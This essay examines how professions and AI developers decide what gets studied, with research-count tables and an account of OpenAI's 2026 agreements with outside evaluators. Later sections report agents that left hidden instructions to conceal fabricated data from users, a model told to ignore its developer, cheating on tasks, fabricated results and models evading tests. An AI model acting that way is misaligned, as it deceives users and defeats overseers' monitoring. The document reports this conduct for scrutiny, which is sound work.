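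Parsons also wrote that skill in treating the sick gives doctors no special competence in deciding how people should pay for care, a limit on expertise that supporters of self-regulation tend to forget. Society might still want doctors to decide that, but their medical training isn't a reason to let them. Similarly, an AI developer's engineers may know better than anyone how a model works, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much danger the public should accept.

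### Deciding what the problem is

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete over jurisdiction, meaning the recognised right to handle a certain kind of problem. They win it largely by defining the problem. A priest may see heavy drinking as a sin, a judge as an offence and a doctor as a disease, and each description comes with its own expert, treatment and measure of success. Once doctors have persuaded others that it is a disease, researchers studying drinking will probably compare treatments and are much less likely to examine the effect of alcohol prices.

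Freidson made a more radical version of the claim about medicine. He argued that, for a sociologist, a disease is a social category that doctors create when they discover and diagnose it. He set the biology aside, without denying that germs exist, to ask how the organisation of medical work affects which conditions doctors recognise and how they manage patients. This is a choice about what to study, so it isn't evidence that doctors get the categories wrong.

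Something similar happens when an AI model lies to a customer. An engineer will probably see a fault in training, a security officer may see something closer to a disloyal employee, and a consumer lawyer may see a misleading product. A developer that commissions a model evaluation will learn how often the model lies under test conditions, but not whether the sales department knew, because that question is part of the problem as the lawyer sees it.

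Medicine's recent debate about its own professionalism shows how much the definition matters. In a series on the subject, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, *CMAJ* (2012), compared the questions doctors and sociologists asked. It quotes the sociologists Frederic Hafferty and Brian Castellani, who described medicine's leaders as wanting to rally their troops, while "Sociology wanted to understand the war." Many articles by physicians focused on individual behaviour, urging practising doctors to return to altruism and medical schools to teach older ideals. Sociologists asked whether health organisations were set up to promote professional conduct and whether hospitals could assess it.

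In a hypothetical hospital, junior doctors keep sending patients home without their test results. If the hospital investigates the doctors' conduct, it will interview them, find that some are careless, and put on a course about responsibility to patients. If it investigates the ward, it may find that each doctor has thirty patients, that managers reward quick discharges, and that the nurse who notices the missing results has no way to stop a discharge. Both inquiries would report true things, and the course might help a little. But the managers would be the ones commissioning the inquiry, and the first one would make them look very good.

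Insiders don't always ask the narrow question. Hafferty was himself a professor of medical education at the Mayo Clinic, and he praised a statement on professionalism from the heart and chest surgeons' society of Great Britain and Ireland for including the quality of care. The contrast in *CMAJ* rests on sociologists' descriptions of the two literatures, not on a count of articles.

The history of medicine went through a similar change. Until roughly the 1960s, physicians wrote most of it, mainly about great doctors and discoveries. Their training helped, since a surgeon can follow an old operating report that most historians would not understand. But patients hardly appeared in these histories. Roy Porter argued in *The Patient's View* (1985) that historians had left out the sick, who for centuries had treated themselves and one another and often called a doctor late or not at all. An accurate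 biography of Joseph Lister, who introduced antiseptic surgery, can still give the impression that what happened to sick people depended mostly on what doctors did.

Physicians also differed from one another. Henry Sigerist, who trained as a doctor, pressed for a social history of medicine decades before Porter, and Straus counted him as an inspiration although the two never met. Parsons found a more typical case in a medical journal. Two surgeons had described how a new technique for removing the prostate caught on slowly, spread to almost every case where anyone could justify it, fell out of favour and finally settled into ordinary use. Parsons thought their description of this one technique was perfect, but that they had missed the pattern of fashion it showed, which runs through the whole profession.

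### Whose account people believe

In "Whose Side Are We On?", a lecture to fellow sociologists, Becker (1967), from the Kansas study, argued that organisations have a "hierarchy of credibility". People assume that those at the top know best because they seem to see the whole organisation, while everyone else sees only part of it. Their account therefore passes as neutral. He observed that sociologists tend to be accused of bias when their research takes a subordinate group's view seriously. They are accused less often when their research takes the superiors' view for granted, though it also takes a side. Warren and Garthwaite (2017) quote him as saying that in medicine, physicians are the superordinates and patients the subordinates.

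Becker thought that researchers couldn't avoid taking sides. But he thought they should still use methods that could disprove the beliefs they favored, and say whose position they had studied the subject from.

It is easy to see how this could affect the choice of questions in an audit. When a company's head of safety tells an evaluator which risks are serious, it sounds like a briefing from an expert. When a contractor who labels training data says that her team skips half the checks, it sounds like a grievance. The evaluator may be entirely honest and still put the first into the plan for the audit and the second into a footnote. (Interviews with ordinary employees, which Sydney Von Arx recommended for OpenAI's programme, would help here if the company didn't choose the employees.)

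An obvious weakness in Becker's argument is that people at the top often do know more, and a patient can be wrong about what is making her ill. His hierarchy explains why listeners believe an account before anyone has checked it, but they can't use it to determine which account is true.

Robert Merton's *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972) examines whether members of a group can understand it better than outsiders can. At the time, some American scholars were arguing that only Black historians could properly understand Black history. Merton took seriously the idea that members of a group know things that strangers miss, but he rejected the claim that only members can know them. Applied consistently, that claim would mean that only women could study women and only the young could study the young, until people could study only themselves. He equally doubted that only a detached outsider can see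 a group clearly. Everyone is an insider to some groups and an outsider to others. Merton wanted insiders and outsiders to exchange what they knew, and he thought each would raise questions the other had missed.

Merton's conclusion supports letting a developer brief an evaluator who then decides what to pursue. But the scholars he had in mind could mostly get their material without each other's permission. Black and white historians can both read a plantation's records, whereas an AI evaluator can read a developer's internal records only with the developer's consent.

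### Auditors and accreditors

Auditors form a profession too, and sociologists have studied how its members define their work. *The Audit Society* (Michael Power, 1997) describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities in the 1980s and 1990s. An auditor can't sit in on every lecture at a university and couldn't judge most of them, so she checks how the university monitors itself, for instance whether each department collects students' opinions and has a procedure for acting on them. The university learns to produce these records and does well at the next audit. Power argued that such an audit mainly reassures the people who ordered it. The records may have very little to do with the teaching, or lecturers may change how they teach to suit the audit.

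Power was making an argument about a trend, and he didn't measure how often audits fail in this way. An audit of a control system can also be a real test of it. For example, METR and Redwood examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found flaws. But if Power is right, auditors will tend to favour questions for which the organisation already keeps records, and a danger that nobody inside has written down will be hard to audit even if nobody is hiding it.

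In *The Power of "Independence"* (1995), Prem Sikka and Hugh Willmott used Abbott's idea of jurisdiction to study British accountancy's claim to independence. Company failures had led critics to ask how auditors could be independent of the directors they dealt with, especially when the same firms sold those directors other services. The accountancy bodies responded with new ethical guidance and disciplinary arrangements, and continued to do most of the regulating themselves. Sikka and Willmott argued that the claim to independence helped accountants defend and extend their jurisdiction. If the public accepts that auditors are independent, the state has less reason to take over the job.

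A profession may defend its territory and also deserve to keep it, so this doesn't show that the auditors' reports were wrong. But whoever writes the rules also decides what independence means. A rule might limit the share of a firm's income that comes from one client, which anyone can check, but not cover the partner whose promotion depends on keeping that client happy. A firm that followed the rule could truthfully call itself independent. AI evaluators who write standards for their own work could make the same mistake, even with good intentions.

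Accreditation comes closest to literal self-study. To keep its accreditation, an American university spends a year or more writing a report, called a self-study, on how well it meets the accrediting body's standards. Reviewers from other universities then read the report, visit the campus and check its claims. The method makes good use of insiders' knowledge, and the people who write the report often learn something from it. The standards determine the questions, but the university chooses the evidence and the emphasis, and the reviewers have a few days on campus to find what it left out.

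There is better evidence on results for hospitals. The Joint Commission, a private body that several associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951, accredits most American hospitals. Its surveyors visit every few years, and hospitals assess themselves against its standards between visits. State agencies inspect hospitals that don't seek accreditation. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with state-inspected ones, using records for about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over at 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited. The patients had come in for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery.

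| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their stay (out of five stars) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

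For every 1,000 medical patients, the accredited hospitals had about four fewer deaths and eight fewer readmissions. Only the difference in readmissions met the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Surgical patients did about equally well in both groups. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did not have significantly fewer deaths or readmissions than those that had used another private accreditor.

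The study can't show that accreditation is useless. Every hospital in it had faced some kind of inspection, so it compared one inspector with another, and both may prevent a lot of harm. The hospitals had also chosen their inspectors themselves, and the accredited ones tended to be larger and were more often teaching hospitals. Statistical adjustment corrects for some of these differences but probably not all. The records covered older patients and a few outcomes, so they would miss other benefits, such as a fire prevented because a surveyor noticed a blocked exit. The study also didn't isolate the effect of self-assessment. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a hospital with a private accreditor's certificate is much safer for patients than one without it.

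### AI safety as something to study

Sociologists have recently begun to study AI safety researchers in the way that Straus's sociologists of medicine studied doctors. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, examines what the task of AI safety is and what counts as expertise in it. It combines three studies. The first covers how selected technical experiments make speculative dangers from rogue AI tangible, for instance through stress tests or through existence proofs, which show that a danger can occur at all. The second maps who works with whom on AI safety publications. The third uses job advertisements to analyse how organisations describe themselves and the people they want while the nature of the work is still unsettled.

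The collaboration maps show that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to for-profit companies. The paper calls AI safety a "space between fields", where universities, AI firms, nonprofits and governments collaborate and trade resources. It argues that the field's contradictions are productive, rather than signs of immaturity or deception.

Straus held a similar position himself, so he would probably have recognised these people and worried about them a little. A researcher who moves between a university and a developer carries knowledge in both directions, as Merton hoped, but she may also adopt the developer's sense of which questions are worth asking and come to think of it as her own. A map of co-authors can't distinguish between these effects because it records only published research. Only an observer on the inside, as Michael Wagner was for the Meta studies,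 could see which questions the researchers had proposed and dropped.

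## Which risks do AI developers study, and which do they leave out?

Published papers at least show what a developer's researchers work on, and several groups have counted them. Developers generally publish far more about how a model behaves in tests than about what happens to the people who use it. Critics often blame commercial interest, and the counts support that explanation for some subjects but not others.

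### Counting the papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024), an early count, covered only technical work on making AI systems safe. Delaney and Guest collected all 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They added two newer approaches that universities and civil society were exploring but on which the three companies had published nothing. After considering what incentive a company had to pursue each approach, they singled out three. These were safety by design (building intrinsically safe systems, for instance with formal proofs of how they will behave), the study of risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and work on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault).

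That count reveals little about harm to users, which was outside its subject. In a broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they credited each institution with its share. By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities published 3,578.

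About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', but the companies concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) and testing. By the end of the period, only the universities were studying ethics and bias. Other researchers cited the companies' papers 78 times each on average, compared with 22 for the universities', which gives the companies some influence over what everyone else studies.

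Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-risk uses of AI and on the risks of products already in use. About 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. The difference is small overall but larger for some subjects. The last column of this table, calculated from their figures, shows how many papers the companies would have published on each subject if they had written about it at the same rate as the universities.

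| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy (false statements, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Influence on behaviour, reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
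| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Companies wrote about medicine and misinformation less than half as often as universities did, and about accuracy twice as often. Neither group wrote much about persuasion, flattery and similar influences on users, so they hardly differ there. That category also includes reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. None of these papers covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

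Keyword counts are a crude measure. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could easily miss a paper about diabetes patients who ask a chatbot for advice. The sample also left out system cards, where developers do discuss persuasion. Strauss and colleagues chose the list of high-risk subjects themselves. They belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, and they propose giving outside researchers access to data from products in use. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but someone worried mainly about biological weapons would have chosen different subjects.

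*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) gives a newer count, which runs to 2025. It examines two harms from relying too heavily on chatbots: addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical reports and system cards of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Developers had addressed discrimination and harmful content from early on, and had paid more attention to cyberattacks and weapons over the last two years. They rarely mentioned addiction or deskilling.

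The leading AI conferences also published little on how AI affects users' thinking or mental health. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety and 10 concerned these effects. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. They acknowledge that both harms have had considerable academic attention, but psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere. The result therefore describes what the people who build and test AI systems study.

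### What developers report about a new model

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

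Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the sample was built. Outside studies were included because they examined one of the seven subjects, and they had also passed peer review, so most were bound to score well. A release report has to cover everything about a model and gets a zero for whatever it omits.

Comparisons among developers are more informative because they show what a developer could have reported. On environmental costs, Meta averaged 2.75, Google 1.13, OpenAI 0.29, and Anthropic and Mistral zero. But Anthropic covers subjects that others leave out. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that model lacked the kind of work on alignment and the model's welfare that he would expect from Anthropic.

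Average scores for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The mix of developers had changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within the same companies. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models and only vaguely for the latest ones. The trend isn't steady. Scores for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and were back at 1.09 in the next quarter, which included only 11 of the models in the sample.

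The study does not cover catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute because these dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. They also scored only how much a developer reported, so a detailed account of a poor test could still get a 3.

### Why the gaps exist

Developers may know more about a risk than they publish. A developer may know from its records exactly how many users talk to its chatbot for six hours a day, for example, and never release the figure. A risk may also have few papers because it isn't very dangerous, or because someone else is responsible for dealing with it. Copyright got about five papers in the count by Strauss and colleagues, but the courts will settle most of the questions there. Nobody knows how many papers a risk deserves, so the counts are better evidence of developers' priorities than of negligence.

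Commercial interest explains much of what developers choose to study. Accuracy is the one large subject on which companies outdid universities, and customers leave a product that gives them wrong answers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Several said that offensive content gets the most attention because it can embarrass the company. On the environment, another said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." The figures fit this explanation well, since developers had already shown that they could report environmental impacts before they mostly stopped.

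The profit motive is harder to apply to nonprofits, whose release reports averaged 0.56, the same as companies' reports. Universities that released models scored only 0.77. If profit were the main reason for silence, nonprofits should have reported more than companies, but they did so on environmental costs and not overall. Some interviewees gave other reasons, such as too few staff and no good tests for most of the subjects. It is also easy to fit a commercial motive to almost any result. If companies had published more on medicine, a critic could have said that they wanted to sell to hospitals.

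Access explains why others don't fill the gaps. Only the developer has the records of what users asked and what the model replied, and only the developer knows how many people labelled its data and what they earned. Just 8% of release reports covered that labour, and outsiders published almost nothing on it. But lack of access can't explain why the companies themselves write so little about products in use, since they hold the records. (They don't hold everything. One person told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing won't disclose even the postal code of a data centre, which a developer would need to work out its emissions.)

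The third explanation is a division of labour, in which companies do the work that needs unreleased models and a lot of computing, and universities do the rest. This looks roughly right for bias, medicine and misinformation. Universities published about six papers on medicine for every one from a company, although they published only a little over twice as many papers in total. The explanation works less well for addiction, which technical researchers in both places didn't study. A psychologist can survey people who feel dependent on a chatbot, but she needs the developer's records to tell how common dependence is or whether a change to the product made it worse, so dividing the labour doesn't help much if she can't get them.

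Critics also disagree about which risks the developers neglect. Strauss and colleagues say they neglect present harms, and blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the leading companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophes because preventing a rare disaster gives them no reliable advantage over competitors. These complaints could both be true. Much alignment research makes today's models more helpful and easier to sell, but it may do little to protect a teenager who is attached to a chatbot or to prevent a disaster that no model can yet cause.

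### How safety research moved into companies

A division of labour also needs universities that can do their share. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 90% of notable AI models came from industry by 2024, and Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. According to the paper, universities should study questions that don't interest shareholders, but the same lack of money that drove the research into companies makes this hard.

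Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how companies and nonprofits came to do much of the research on AI safety. Universities could not afford to train the largest models, and peer review was too slow for people who expected human-level AI within a few years. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, though some employees report having little more access than academics do. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there was still room for research without a commercial use even as the business grew, but he thought staying insulated from commerce would probably be harder now.

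Researchers in AI safety and ethics interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about commercial companies' influence on what the field studies, and about whether the companies' own research was rigorous and neutral. There is still a case for having researchers inside these companies. The study also stresses the value of companies' skilled researchers and data on real use. With the company's permission, a scientist who works there can check a worrying pattern against millions of conversations the same afternoon.

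The move makes it harder to use universities as a benchmark. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics in this field now largely follow industry, testing and refining whatever the companies build. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that lax rules on disclosing industry funding let companies shape research inside universities. If these sources are right, the last column of the table above understates what independent researchers would have published on the neglected subjects, because the universities' rate already reflects the companies' priorities.

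Nonprofits avoid some of these pressures, but they have funders too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Coefficient is one of a few donors that worry mainly about catastrophes, and many of the people these donors support have worked at the AI companies or have friends there. Nonprofits may therefore sincerely choose much the same risks as the companies' safety teams. This overlap would matter less if researchers with other concerns had comparable funding.

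### When developers publish bad news about themselves

Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its researchers, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, had found some agents leaving instructions to hide mistakes from the user. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its record into a summary, and a successor continues from there. The Sol agents had added the instructions to these summaries for their successors to follow.

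The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes two examples in *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026). One agent, which was building a financial model, could not find the historical data the user had asked for. In its summary, it proposed filling in plausible figures for 2024, told its successor to disclose this only if asked, and recommended that the final reply contain only a link to the file. The other agent, which was compiling a supplier directory without internet access, noted in its summary that the sources might not match their labels and advised against mentioning this unless necessary. The successor did not act on the instruction in either case.

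OpenAI's own monitoring caught the behaviour. Its researchers then scanned the training data and found 27 summaries with instructions that resembled jailbreaks (prompts meant to override a model's rules). That number is hard to judge without knowing how many summaries they scanned. In a similar case, an unreleased model in the Astra series had written a summary that told the successor to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI says it has fixed the specific problem in Sol.

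OpenAI had already published some unflattering results in June. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in the system card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI would have had difficulty keeping the cheating quiet, because METR detected more of it than in any public model it had tested. METR estimated that the model could finish tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure reliable. The summaries are better evidence of candour because they came from agents that OpenAI had not yet released, so it could probably have said nothing and nobody outside would have known.

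METR argued that it is reassuring when OpenAI's monitoring catches fairly obvious misbehaviour and the company reports it, because the monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies as well. A later model that misbehaved much less might be more worrying, METR added, because it could have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* objected that OpenAI's card seemed to treat supervision by users as a safeguard, although people buy agents so that they don't have to supervise them, and many users could not recognise a serious mistake until it had done damage.

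These cases count against the view that developers bury whatever embarrasses them. They are weaker evidence about how developers choose what to study, because AI companies already like to discuss the danger of models that deceive people. Transformer's earlier article calls this "safety-washing": company leaders warn of catastrophe, then present themselves as the people responsible enough to prevent it. A report that OpenAI caught its model hiding errors can help the company present itself that way.

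The charge goes a little too far in this case. When an agent invents a client's financial history, that is also an ordinary product defect, and a competitor's sales staff could quote the report to a bank. Publishing it had some commercial downside for OpenAI, even if the subject suited the company.

Similarly, Anthropic's March 2025 report on misuse of its model Claude described fraudulent recruiters, people writing malware and a network of fake accounts for political influence. Strauss and colleagues cite the report but observe that companies' occasional disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and leave out ordinary profitable uses that may do as much harm. The harm came from criminals in the Anthropic report and from a correctable training fault in the OpenAI report. A developer would more clearly be acting against its own interests if it published evidence that a product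 working as intended and selling well caused harm, such as addiction or perhaps job losses.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI has a team that studies the economic effects of AI. In October 2024 the company broke up its AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage had led, and moved that team's economic researchers under its chief economist (Fortune, 2024). Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at the company, left in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported why he left, relying on unnamed sources.

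eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises that report. In an internal farewell message, Cunningham wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of the team had also left. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Cunningham now works at METR.

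After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal message. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that he urged OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. The company also said that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society.

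Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should offer remedies when it publishes bad news about jobs, which would be reasonable, or that it should publish less of the bad news. Neither the company's statement, which describes how much the team studies, nor the WIRED report settles whether managers held anything back. Outsiders can't read the unpublished drafts, and Cunningham may have judged the quality of the work differently from his managers. Still, he was in a position to know, and the complaint concerns the kind of harm on which a company's interest and the public's differ most.

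A former OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously to Transformer described something similar in the company's safety research. He said an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and posts before publication and mostly commented on how they would look. The staff set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Researchers adjusted in advance, and he asked why anyone would put so much time into a project they expected would never get clearance. Researchers who reason this way choose other projects, so the company doesn't have to refuse the ones they avoid.

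## Who decides what outside evaluators examine?

Outside evaluators need OpenAI to give them access, though they don't need its communications staff to approve an idea before they start work on it. The two sides usually negotiate first over what the evaluators will study. Some of these negotiations became partly public in autumn 2026 because the heads of two AI companies had made large promises in September.

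On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Altman replied with the same pledge for OpenAI. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo welcomed the promises but warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

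Until then, evaluators had often received models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the worst failures could happen then. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

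Employee-level access would also let evaluators follow up on whatever they happen to notice. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, made this point in remarks carried by Boise State Public Radio, writing that auditors need such access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, and thezvi quotes the announcement at length. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope, which determines the access, resources and safety arrangements. All four cover alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally, but their terms differ a good deal.

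| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | What misaligned behaviour came out of one training run, including failures OpenAI missed? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix faults? |
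| Where the question came from | Four claims that Apollo had already published | METR's proposal, narrowed to one run | OpenAI's existing tests | The needs of OpenAI's researchers |
| Models and period | Selected public and unreleased models, for agreed periods | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Selected public and unreleased models | Training runs |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | A first phase, with a second study under discussion | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Continuing collaboration |
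| Contact with staff | People OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI lists models and records, not staff | Researchers OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential material | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material | Findings, except on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

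Apollo seems to have chosen its own questions. On 1 October, six weeks before the announcement, it published *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which contains four claims that it thought any developer of advanced AI must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors.
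2. Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI's description of the pilot contains the same four claims in nearly the same words. In this case OpenAI accepted an outsider's questions, and its critics could give it more credit for that.

OpenAI kept control of the material that Apollo can use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Apollo can see relevant code, data and training results, and can run its own queries on versions of a model that OpenAI saved during training, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has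 agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. This helps evaluators who already know whom to ask for, but it does less for those who would have learned something from a chance conversation with an employee they didn't know.

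The limits on models and periods matter more for some of Apollo's claims than for others. "Models never attempted subversion during internal use" is a claim about every model on every day. One clear attempt would refute it, even if Apollo saw only a small part of the records. But if Apollo finds nothing, it can say little about the records it did not see. If a company had used ten models internally and two had attempted subversion, an evaluator with the complete records of one randomly chosen model would have an 80% chance of missing both.

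By early December Apollo was complaining in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. EconoTimes describes the study as a test of whether models act against users, which isn't quite what Apollo was studying, so its account of the dispute may also be imprecise. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could say something about what that part of the training rewarded but almost nothing about internal use.

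Transluce's assignment is unusual because it covers what OpenAI chooses to test. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. If OpenAI had twelve good tests for lying but none for an agent that quietly gives itself extra permissions, Transluce could report the missing test. However, it has only six weeks and a selection of models, and it can't publicly share results on models that OpenAI hasn't released.

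Goodfire will use its tools for examining models' internal workings to monitor training runs and help OpenAI find the causes of bad behaviour. Mother Jones objected that Goodfire's "deep access" to OpenAI's systems could mean almost anything. thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could easily do more for safety than the other three studies, since the people who can fix a fault will read about it first, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI is safe.

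A developer also influences which questions get studied by choosing whom to invite. Apollo specialises in scheming, so it proposed to study that, and Goodfire would naturally propose to look inside models. None of the four would be likely to propose a study of people who depend on a chatbot, a subject that developers' own researchers also rarely study. OpenAI did say, as quoted by ITPro, that it will keep working with several outside groups to build up "diverse expertise and approaches". Until it has built up that diversity, the programme covers the questions that alignment researchers ask, regardless of who writes the individual agreements.

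### What METR asked for

In October METR published a proposal for assessing the alignment of a developer's models. According to Mother Jones, it outlined a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of the developer's AI agents. OpenAI described it as a broad survey of misalignment. For its experiments, METR wanted about as much access to code and computing as the developer's own staff usually get when they research such questions. That would cover the developer's simulation tools and the code that trains its models.

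METR's standard of access is more exact than Altman's "employee-like access", since what employees can see depends on their jobs. It also ties access to the question being evaluated, so an evaluator with a narrower question is entitled to see less. A developer can therefore agree to the standard and still keep the evaluator away from most of the company by agreeing only to a narrow question.

OpenAI agreed to let METR assess one reinforcement learning run, its largest so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. METR can sample saved versions of the model, the records of its attempts in training and in tests, and OpenAI's records of misbehaviour from that run. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can search the records, analyse what it finds, design experiments to draw out bad behaviour, and change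 direction as it learns more.

OpenAI does not seem to have chosen something safe for METR to examine. Its largest run presumably matters a great deal to its future models. Training was also where its researchers found the GPT-5.6 Sol agents leaving instructions to hide their mistakes. A company that wanted a clean report could have offered an older and smaller run. METR also has real freedom within the run and may find failures that nobody at OpenAI thought of.

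Examining one training run can't show whether a fault is common to several, or what models do once staff put them to work. thezvi notes that METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face break-in as its example. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposed investigating incidents by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. An evaluator investigating an incident starts with a known problem and traces it, often through several teams, while one assigned to a training run searches that run's records for problems.

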